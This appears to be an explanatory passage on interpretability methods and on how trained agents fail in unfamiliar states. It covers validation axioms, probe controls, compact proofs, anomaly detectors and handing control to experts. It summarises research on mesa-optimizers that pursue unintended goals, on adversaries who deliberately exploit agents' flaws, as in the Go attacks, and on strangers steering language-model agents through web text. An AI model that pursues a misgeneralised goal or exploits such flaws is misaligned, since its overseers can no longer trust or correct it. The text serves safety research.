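The force determines the acceleration, so a model that sees only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their models may not use the quantities the probes found. The long-memory models also made better predictions, so nothing in the original task favoured Newton's method over Kepler's. Adding a second heavy planet would distinguish the two methods, because the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses.

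### When is an altered test fair?

Any learner, including a person, will fail if its surroundings change enough. A drop in score is evidence of a shortcut only if the intended method would still have worked. In Pong, the intended method would have worked because the ball behaved as before. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, a new maze also makes remembered routes useless, and people's scores fell too.

The method also requires that the agent be able to see the altered objects. The PPO agents see small greyscale images, so an object that turns red differs from the original only in brightness and may be harder for them to see than for a person. In Breakout, turning the blocks red did not hurt the PPO agent's score, which went from 391 to 413, but turning the paddle and ball red ruined its play. The agent may have relied too much on their usual brightness, or it may have been unable to see them.

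Training a new agent on the altered version is a useful check. It supports the results for Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. In the 2024 study, PPO agents' scores in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 2,312 to 456 on the new maze, but agents trained on that maze scored 2,228. In Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, however, PPO agents scored 0 even when they trained on that version, while people's scores rose from about 2,300 to 12,200. Removing the danger made the game easier for people but left the agents with no early rewards to learn from.

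People also start with knowledge that the agents lack, such as that coins in video games are usually worth collecting. An agent that has only seen the coin at the end of a level can't tell whether the coin or the location matters. Moving the coin is a fair test of what the agent learned, but not of how well it learns. For the same reason, the human comparison can show that an altered game is no harder for people, but it can't support the broad conclusion about intelligence in the 2025 paper's title.

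Even a fair alteration tests only one change, and a different one may give the opposite result. In a second version of Freeway with stationary cars, which apparently stand at the edge of the screen, the PPO agent improved from 31 to 39 and IMPALA fell from 33 to 11. In the version described earlier, PPO fell to 8 and IMPALA improved slightly. A researcher who tried only one version would have reached the wrong conclusion about which agent copes with stationary cars.

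## How an explanation of a network is checked, and how it can mislead

One wrong answer on a valid input shows that a network is not exact. To show that it is exact, researchers have to test every valid input or prove that none fails. Neither result identifies the procedure the network uses, and evidence from inside the network can also mislead.

### A network that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of two conditions to hold. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. For example, setting a to true and c to false satisfies both "a or b" and "b or not c". The known method takes time proportional to the length of the formula. It treats "a or b" as two implications: if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. It then follows chains of these implications.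 The formula has no solution exactly when the chains force some variable to be false if it is true, and true if it is false.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. The model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. They concluded that it tries out assignments instead of following implications.

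The first layer parses the formula, bringing the two halves of each clause together at one position. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons account for nearly all of the layer's effect on the answer, and all of them make the answer "satisfiable" more likely. How strongly each one responds depends on which of the 32 possible assignments satisfy the formula. A strong response from any one of them is enough to produce that answer.

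Trying every assignment is a correct algorithm, and it suits a two-layer network because all 32 tests can run at once, whereas following a chain of implications can take many steps. But each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, which passes a million at 20 variables, so the method is practical only because the formulas are small. The network also makes some errors, so it is probably best described as an imperfect version of a correct but inefficient algorithm.

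### Checking every step

The network's answers can't support this account by themselves. Any correct 2-SAT program, including one that follows implications, would agree with the network on 99.76% of the test formulas. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require an explanation to match the network's intermediate states as well. They write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network, along with rules for translating activations into symbols (such as a list of clauses) and symbols back into activations. The program then has to meet four conditions, which they call axioms:

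1. If the program and the network both run from the start to any given step, their states match after translation.
2. If a single step of the program starts from the network's own translated state, its result matches the network's next state.
3. If the program replaces all of the network's steps up to a given point, the network's final answer stays the same.
4. If the program replaces only one step, the final answer also stays the same.

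Each condition may fail on a small share of inputs, and the researchers estimate that share from a test set. Checking steps one at a time is not enough because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as half of them.

The parsing step matched on every test formula, if the order of the two halves of a clause is ignored. Replacing it changed the final answer on about 4% of formulas. Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron switches on if any assignment from a certain set satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which also allow for assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits at 95% confidence.

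| Description of the neurons | At least one of the 34 predicted wrongly | Final answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of assignments | 30.9% of formulas | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% of formulas | 1.3% |

The simpler description reproduces the network's answers better but the activity of its neurons worse, so someone who measured only the answers would have preferred the less accurate account of the mechanism.

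Both descriptions also omit how strongly a neuron responds, because they predict only whether it is on or off. When the researchers converted "on" back into activations, they had to use an artificially high value. Without it, the replacement changed the answer on up to 25% of formulas, so the strength of the response evidently matters.

Whether an explanation passes also depends on how closely the states have to match. Palumbo and colleagues applied their axioms to the Clock account of a network that adds modulo 113. The account passed every test when they treated intermediate states as equal if those states had the same effect on later steps. It failed completely when they instead compared the values at one step after rounding to one decimal place.

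### One network, many explanations

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same strict test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two bits. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including these:

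- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The researchers first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, then tried to interpret them. They found 85, and each circuit's neurons could be read as logical operations in an average of about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that might hold the intermediate values. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activations and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network.

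As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, but preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if the goal is only to predict or control a network. Their XOR example also poses little problem for deciding whether a network uses a heuristic or an algorithm, because both formulas are right on all four inputs. The problem is more serious when two explanations agree on every tested input but disagree elsewhere, as the two sorting methods did on long lists. Researchers can decide between the explanations by testing an input on which they disagree, but only if they have thought of both.

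Internal representations can help distinguish procedures that give the same answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva converted each program into 100 transformers with different designs and weights.

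To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If q is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, then

score = 1 − |2q − 1|

A score of 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the networks, and 0 means it always can. Networks built from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting networks but 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

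This method can show that two networks share a procedure without identifying what that procedure is. In principle, researchers could compare a trained network with one built by hand to run the known optimal algorithm. But they would first need a reliable circuit to know which parts of the trained network don't matter.

### Controls for probes

Translating activations into symbols is much like probing, and a probe can succeed because of what it has itself learned. The probe that recovered remainders after division by 16 even from an untrained network had an easy task, because in base 8 the remainder depends only on the last digit and on whether the digit before it is odd. An untrained network scrambles its input but usually keeps most of the information, so a probe can still read many simple properties.

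Researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input. If the probe does equally well there, its success is no evidence that training taught the network anything about the property. The comparison can also make a weak result informative, such as that of the seventh-move probe in chess. If the probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained one, training has added something.

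Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another control, in which they assign a random label to each word and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, it is probably powerful enough to have memorized most of its answers.

### Small changes to the input

A circuit's faithfulness score comes from a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits in image classifiers by removing parts of the network for as long as the circuit's outputs stayed close to the full network's on sampled images. They then tested whether the outputs would also stay close for every slightly altered version of those images. This was true of 46.5% of circuits for small colour photographs, 27.6% for traffic signs, 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for a data set called TaxiNet.

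Hadad and colleagues also repeated the search with a verifier, a program that can prove that the outputs stay close for every input in a range. All the resulting circuits passed by construction. They were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons for digits instead of 12.6, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

The same paper shows how ablation can make an unnecessary part look essential. Suppose a network computes b XOR a XOR a. The two copies of a cancel, so the answer is always b. Removing only one copy changes the output, which suggests that both are needed, but removing both leaves the output correct.

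Explanations of language models can be fragile too. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied replacement networks, which imitate a model's layers using features that are easier to interpret. In five families of models, input changes that barely affected meaning altered which features were dominant, and so altered the explanation. The researchers also calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the gap between the replacement and the original, and reduced it by taking the limit into account when training the replacement.

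Such guarantees apply to inputs close to familiar ones, not to a list ten times as long as any in training or a position in which another part of the network overrides the one being explained. An account of Leela's look-ahead based only on solved puzzles, for example, would have missed the override in the forgotten puzzles.

### When nobody finds an algorithm

Researchers mostly find the kinds of mechanism they look for. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. The neurons that Llama uses for addition can look like rules about particular numbers or like parts of a circular representation, depending on which patterns researchers try to fit. Circuits are also only one of several ways to describe a mechanism. For example, Barez and colleagues recall work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as machines moving between a fixed set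 of states.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper adds that researchers often pick tasks they expect to be able to explain, which may give the false impression that networks generally learn neat programs. Casper therefore trained two networks on hidden rules and challenged others to recover the rules.

The first network classified images of digits by their distance from one image. Very similar and very different images got one label, and those in between got the other. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found detectors inside the network for that image and for its opposite, and recovered the rule.

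The second network was a one-layer transformer that assigned pairs of numbers between 0 and 112 to two classes. The correct labels came from a hidden rule that combined two curved boundaries, a straight boundary, and a remainder after division by 8. The network labeled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained much of how it did this but did not recover the rule. They argued that the network had never learned the rule and had mostly memorized, in compressed form, the shapes of the regions covered by the two classes. Casper wrote that the network seemed to "label points by interpolating from nearby ones". He accepted the solution and counted it as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn programs.

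The network makes errors, so it doesn't implement the hidden rule exactly, but it could still follow some other orderly procedure. Another researcher later argued that it does. If the pairs form a grid with one row for each first number, every row follows one of six patterns, such as a single class throughout or one switch from one class to the other. Some neurons favour one class across a whole row, and others favour a class on the left or right part of it. Four of the 1,024 neurons were enough to match 98.7% of the network's answers. The researcher was not certain of this account, and both explanations may be partly right, since the network could have a general method for combining row patterns but memorize where each row switches.

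A failed search is evidence only about the forms of explanation that people tried. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given behaviour, so a long description may mean only that nobody has found the short one. Failure is more informative if the same method reliably finds algorithms in networks known to have them. In this case there was also a sign that something was missing, because the original solution did not explain why the network, as Casper noted, made errors only near the curved boundaries and handled the remainder part of the rule very well.

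### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to report the largest of four numbers and proved lower bounds on their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible lists. The networks are tiny, with about 8,300 weights each and no layers of ordinary neurons.

The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every list. This gives the exact accuracy without an explanation of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. An explanation can reduce the number of lists to check. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a network is right on a varied list if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the list 12, 50, 31, 7, it is enough to check lists that contain 50, end in 7 and use at most one other number from the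 original list.

Shorter proofs simplify the network further, for instance by treating attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. Instead of setting the unexplained parts to their average values, as ablation often does, a proof has to assume that they do as much damage as they possibly could. The guarantee therefore weakens as the explanation becomes less precise:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
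|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst case for groups of smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate attention and the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Assume the worst case for groups, with a cruder estimate of how separate effects combine | 2 million | 34.9% |

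The networks are the same in every row, so a low guarantee does not mean that they perform badly. A high guarantee is evidence of understanding only when the proof is short, since the highest guarantee comes from the proof that uses no explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at it.

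Gross and colleagues found some support for using proofs in this way. In their explanation, attention follows a single "size" direction, which was on average about 620 times as strong as the next one. In networks where this direction was more dominant, proofs of the same length tended to give higher guarantees. But the relationship was loose, accounting for only 41% of the variation even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

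The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks is that small unexplained errors compound. Gross and colleagues simplified several of the attention head's components separately, and each simplification introduced little error. In the actual network these errors don't combine in the worst possible way, but the researchers knew of no short argument to prove this, so they had to assume the worst case. Their bound on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee practically useless. They suggest that future work might estimate how errors typically combine instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

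## Trusting an agent in states unlike its training

Nobody can yet prove that a large network is right on every input, so people who rely on one have to judge it mainly by its test scores. How far they can trust those scores depends on whether the agent's flaws will turn up only by chance or someone will go looking for them.

### How often a rare flaw turns up

Suppose an agent has a flaw that matters only in a situation found in 0.1% of games. Over n independent games,

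chance of meeting the situation at least once = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to about 10% for 100 games, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. Wu estimated that large vulnerable rings in Go are rarer than this, so one player might never see one, but they would appear regularly on a server that hosts thousands of games a day. An opponent who can steer play, like the ring adversary, can create them deliberately, so their natural frequency doesn't matter.

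In ordinary drift, familiar situations become more or less common. Test scores remain useful if testers have kept a separate score for each kind of situation. The rule "report the last item" scores 100% on ascending lists and 25% on the others, so it scores 99.25% when 99% of lists are ascending and 62.5% when half are. Testers who know the two separate scores can calculate the overall score for any mix of these lists, but they can't predict the rule's score on a kind of list they have never tested.

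*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) reports results for agents that decide how many copies of a service to run as traffic changes. A PPO agent trained on randomly varying traffic never missed its service target on constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic. Its violations rose to 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on sudden surges. An agent trained with another method had only 8.1 violations on bursty traffic, but it generally kept more copies running.

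Rare accidents are hard to rule out by testing. If an agent passes all n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. It therefore has to pass about 3,000 tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, and the tests have to come from the same conditions as real use. Passing them also doesn't show how bad a failure would be.

An agent's average score is a very poor measure of how well it will do against someone who searches for its flaws. KataGo was already superhuman on average when the attacks on it succeeded. A more useful measure is the computation needed to find a working attack, which the Go researchers reported as a share of the computation used to train KataGo.

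### Search, extra training and exact code

Tree search recovers nearly all of Leela's forgotten chess moves but often fails against rings of stones in Go, which the value network also misjudges. Search also requires a model of what each action leads to. The rules of a board game provide an exact model, but a robot usually has to rely on predictions that may also be wrong in unfamiliar states.

Adding rare cases to training teaches an agent the intended goal if there are enough of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earned nearly as much reward as going to the cheese. With ordinary training, agents learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar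 game with cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough.

An agent that ignores the cheese loses little reward on average if the cheese is rarely outside the corner. But on the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible result on that level) can be close to the full reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested training methods that keep choosing the levels with the highest estimated regret. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when the cheese was outside the corner in 1% of levels. The most advanced one worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels tested, down to 0.001%.

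That version used a program that calculated the best possible result for each level. Without it, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely got a high score by chance, so the method underestimated what was possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that nearly minimizing the worst-case regret rules out this kind of failure. The proof applies only to levels that the designers can generate, and only if the reward is right on all of them.

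Exact code avoids the problem for the parts of the task people already understand. A chess program can look up endgames in a tablebase, and a Nim program can use the XOR rule. In the traffic study, a hand-written rule based on current processor use beat many of the trained agents when conditions changed, although someone had to choose its thresholds well. Giving a network an exact result as an input is less dependable than letting code make the decision. KataGo receives liberty counts and the moves forbidden by superko, yet it still misjudges rings and gifts.

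### Detecting unfamiliar states

Another approach is to accept that the agent will fail in some states and try to detect when it enters one. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that an agent had learned to land. They introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each run. They measured each detector by its AUROC, roughly the chance that it scores a moment after the fault as more abnormal than the same moment in a fault-free run. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of five faults.

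| Fault | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty moments | Average delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Engine control sticks | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movement gradually speeds up | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movement changes only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, was also the slowest, with an average delay of 272 steps. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had given in a set of normal flights. Most faulty moments scored higher than their normal counterparts, but the scores didn't cross that threshold until late in the run, if at all.

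In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six tasks, including walking robots and a version of Breakout. They trained ten agents per task. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.958 and raised its first alarm after about 11 steps. It learns to predict the next state from the current one and the current state from the next, then looks for unusual differences in accuracy between the two predictions. They recommend a simpler version that only predicts forwards, which did about as well.

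These averages cover only the four faults whose severity could be controlled in all six tasks. They exclude late sensor readings, which were tested in two tasks and on which even the best detector scored only about 0.68.

False alarms are also a serious problem when faults are rare. To catch 95% of faulty moments, the best detector would raise a false alarm at 12.8% of normal ones. If one moment in 1,000 were faulty, only about one alarm in 136 would be genuine. At the stricter threshold used to measure delay, about 5% of normal moments set off an alarm, which means about 25 false alarms in a fault-free run of 500 steps.

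A state can also be unfamiliar without involving a fault. A detector that looks for surprising changes would not flag a ring in Go, since every move has the effect that the rules prescribe. Mittag and colleagues included a detector for unusual combinations of state and action, which suits the Go case better, but it ranked only tenth. They tested it on faults in sensors and controls, so its rank doesn't show how well it would detect a legal position that the agent misjudges.

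### Asking for help and handing over control

An agent could instead ask for help when it is uncertain. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. When the agent's action probabilities showed uncertainty, a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, chose the action. This improved results, but less than asking equally often at random times. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

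To find out what a better method could do, the researchers trained a helper directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A helper given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal activations asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all, but the evidence is indirect, because a helper could fail to use information that is present but hard to extract. If they are right, no measure of the agent's own uncertainty could reveal that it is ignoring the coin.

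Asking for help at random also did surprisingly well in a larger comparison. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested 23 methods of deciding when to yield control to an expert, on 19 tasks. No method was best on more than three tasks. In ten tasks, a method that had practised with the expert under the test conditions did substantially better, so the main weakness was in deciding when to ask.

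*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an agent for electricity networks that hands control to a simpler, conventional optimization program when its uncertainty is too high. The designers set the uncertainty threshold using a separate set of states in which the agent does much worse than a reference policy, and they choose what fraction of these critical states the threshold may miss. This controls the miss rate on the states they collected, but the agent could still fail in a new way while its uncertainty is low, and the threshold would not catch it.

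Another design works without having to recognize unfamiliar states. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes work by Musau and colleagues in which a program repeatedly calculates every state the system could reach in the next short interval. If any of them is unsafe, a safety controller takes over. The safety guarantee depends on how accurately the program models the system and how well it defines "unsafe". The design is better suited to preventing collisions than slow mistakes, such as choosing a losing plan.

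Proofs about the network itself would be stronger, but a proof of high overall accuracy doesn't rule out failures. A compact proof that a network is right on at least 95.3% of all lists of four numbers still allows it to fail on up to 790,000 of them. That may be acceptable for random inputs. But an attacker who can choose the inputs needs only one failure, so defending against them requires a proof that covers every input they could use.

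### Are heuristics safer than internal search?

Researchers disagree about which kind of learned procedure is more worrying. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defends the "heuristics hypothesis" that networks consist of many simple functions whose outputs feed into one another. On this view, a network generalizes by combining these functions in ways that did not occur in training. The essay suggests more tentatively that learning and combining enough of them could produce human-level AI and beyond.

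"Heuristic" has a broader meaning here that includes logical operations such as AND and OR, which can be combined into an exact XOR circuit. The hypothesis also allows for planning, as long as simple functions carry it out. The Sokoban network would fit, since its planning consists of local rules for extending and pruning paths. So even if the hypothesis is true, we can't tell from it whether a network will fail in a new state.

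The essay acknowledges a related objection, that anything can be broken down into simple functions if the bag of heuristics is large enough. Its more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. The existing evidence for that claim is biased, because researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures. A list of the rules active on one input might also have a million entries, and it would not necessarily show what the network would do on another input.

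Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raise a different concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents. If training produces an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might navigate skilfully to the red objects.

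They expect varied environments to favour internal search. Suppose training has a fixed budget P to spend on an agent that will face N situations, each requiring a different policy. A search procedure that contributes x to every situation costs f(x) to learn, and the rest of the budget goes into rules for individual situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose a budget of 1,000 is split evenly across situations, and a search procedure uses 200 of it but adds 10 to the score in each situation. Rules alone are better for 10 situations (100 per situation, compared with 90 with search), but search is better for 100 situations (18 compared with 10). This is a toy model, as Hubinger and colleagues say, and real situations share many features that a single rule can exploit.

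The evidence so far doesn't clearly support the implied contrast, in which a network of heuristics tends to fail clumsily in new states while one that searches may competently pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent competently reaches the wrong place, but nobody has shown that it searches internally. The Sokoban network does plan, yet on large levels it kept the right goal and lost the ability to reach it. This is only weak evidence that planners keep their goals, because its training levels had no obvious proxy for the targets that it could have learned to pursue instead. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

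The risk that an agent will pursue the wrong goal may depend more on the training data than on the mechanism. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two substantially different goals fit the training environment equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

### KataGo and natural concepts

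Some AI safety researchers hope that capable networks will learn roughly the same concepts as people, because those concepts reflect real structure in the world. This idea is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, people could more easily check what a network has learned and tell it what they want.

In an online discussion of the Go attacks, one commenter treated KataGo's failure as evidence against the idea that training tends to lead networks to clear concepts. Liberties are a clear concept in a game with very simple rules. If Wu is right about the mechanism, KataGo learned something that agrees with this concept in almost every ordinary game but fails on rings. If a slightly wrong version of a concept is just as easy to learn, training does not strongly favor the correct one.

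One reply is that the corrupted version is simpler to compute, and that programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark the places a program has visited. Another participant had the opposite intuition about the attack as a whole, because the adversary found a pattern that people could understand and copy when it could have won with moves that made no sense to anyone.

The case against the hypothesis is weaker than it first appears, because Wu's account is unconfirmed. But several independently trained programs misjudge the same positions, so they seem to have converged on a concept, though not the one people use. For someone relying on the hypothesis to make AI safe, that is arguably worse than if each program had made different mistakes.

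### Language-model agents

Some of this applies directly to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing commands and reading the results. A service that handles ten million requests a day will meet a one-in-a-million situation about ten times a day. An agent that reads websites or emails also takes in text written by strangers, some of whom may be trying to steer it. But language models learn from far more varied data than game agents, can write out intermediate steps and can use tools that compute exact answers, so we can't assume that the error rates measured in games apply to them.

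Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used reinforcement learning to train two small language models on one of five text environments at a time, then tested them on all five. The table shows the score changes, in percentage points, for the larger model, which has 7 billion weights.

| Trained on | Same environment | Average of the other four |
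|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Questions answered with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training generalized well within an environment. The larger model's score on hard shopping tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 after training only on easy ones. Little of the improvement carried over to other environments, and the model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on the grid world. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step and the shopping site does not, so the model may have learned to rely on the list. Xi and colleagues found that transfer depends on the format of observations and actions, but they did not test whether reliance on the list caused the drop. Training on several environments gave better overall results.

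In a study from Meta, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents transferred better when their training environments contained more information and required more planning. Step-by-step thinking during training also helped preserve performance in other environments, even when it did not improve the score on the training task, so a developer who looked only at that score might leave out the step-by-step thinking.

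Robots that follow written instructions offer a clearer case of a shortcut. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that saw camera images but not the instructions. It fitted the training data nearly as well as a model that had both, with a loss of 0.13 compared with 0.08, because the scene usually revealed the task. In a new simulator, its success rate was close to zero. This shows that a model can fit the training data without using the instructions, but it doesn't show how heavily a model that receives them relies on this shortcut.

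There is less evidence of language models competently pursuing a wrong goal because their training was ambiguous. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a test in which DeepMind's model Gopher had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask for any unknown values. Gopher asked redundant questions even when there were no unknowns, apparently because it had learned to always ask something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the agent that ran past the coin to illustrate the problem.
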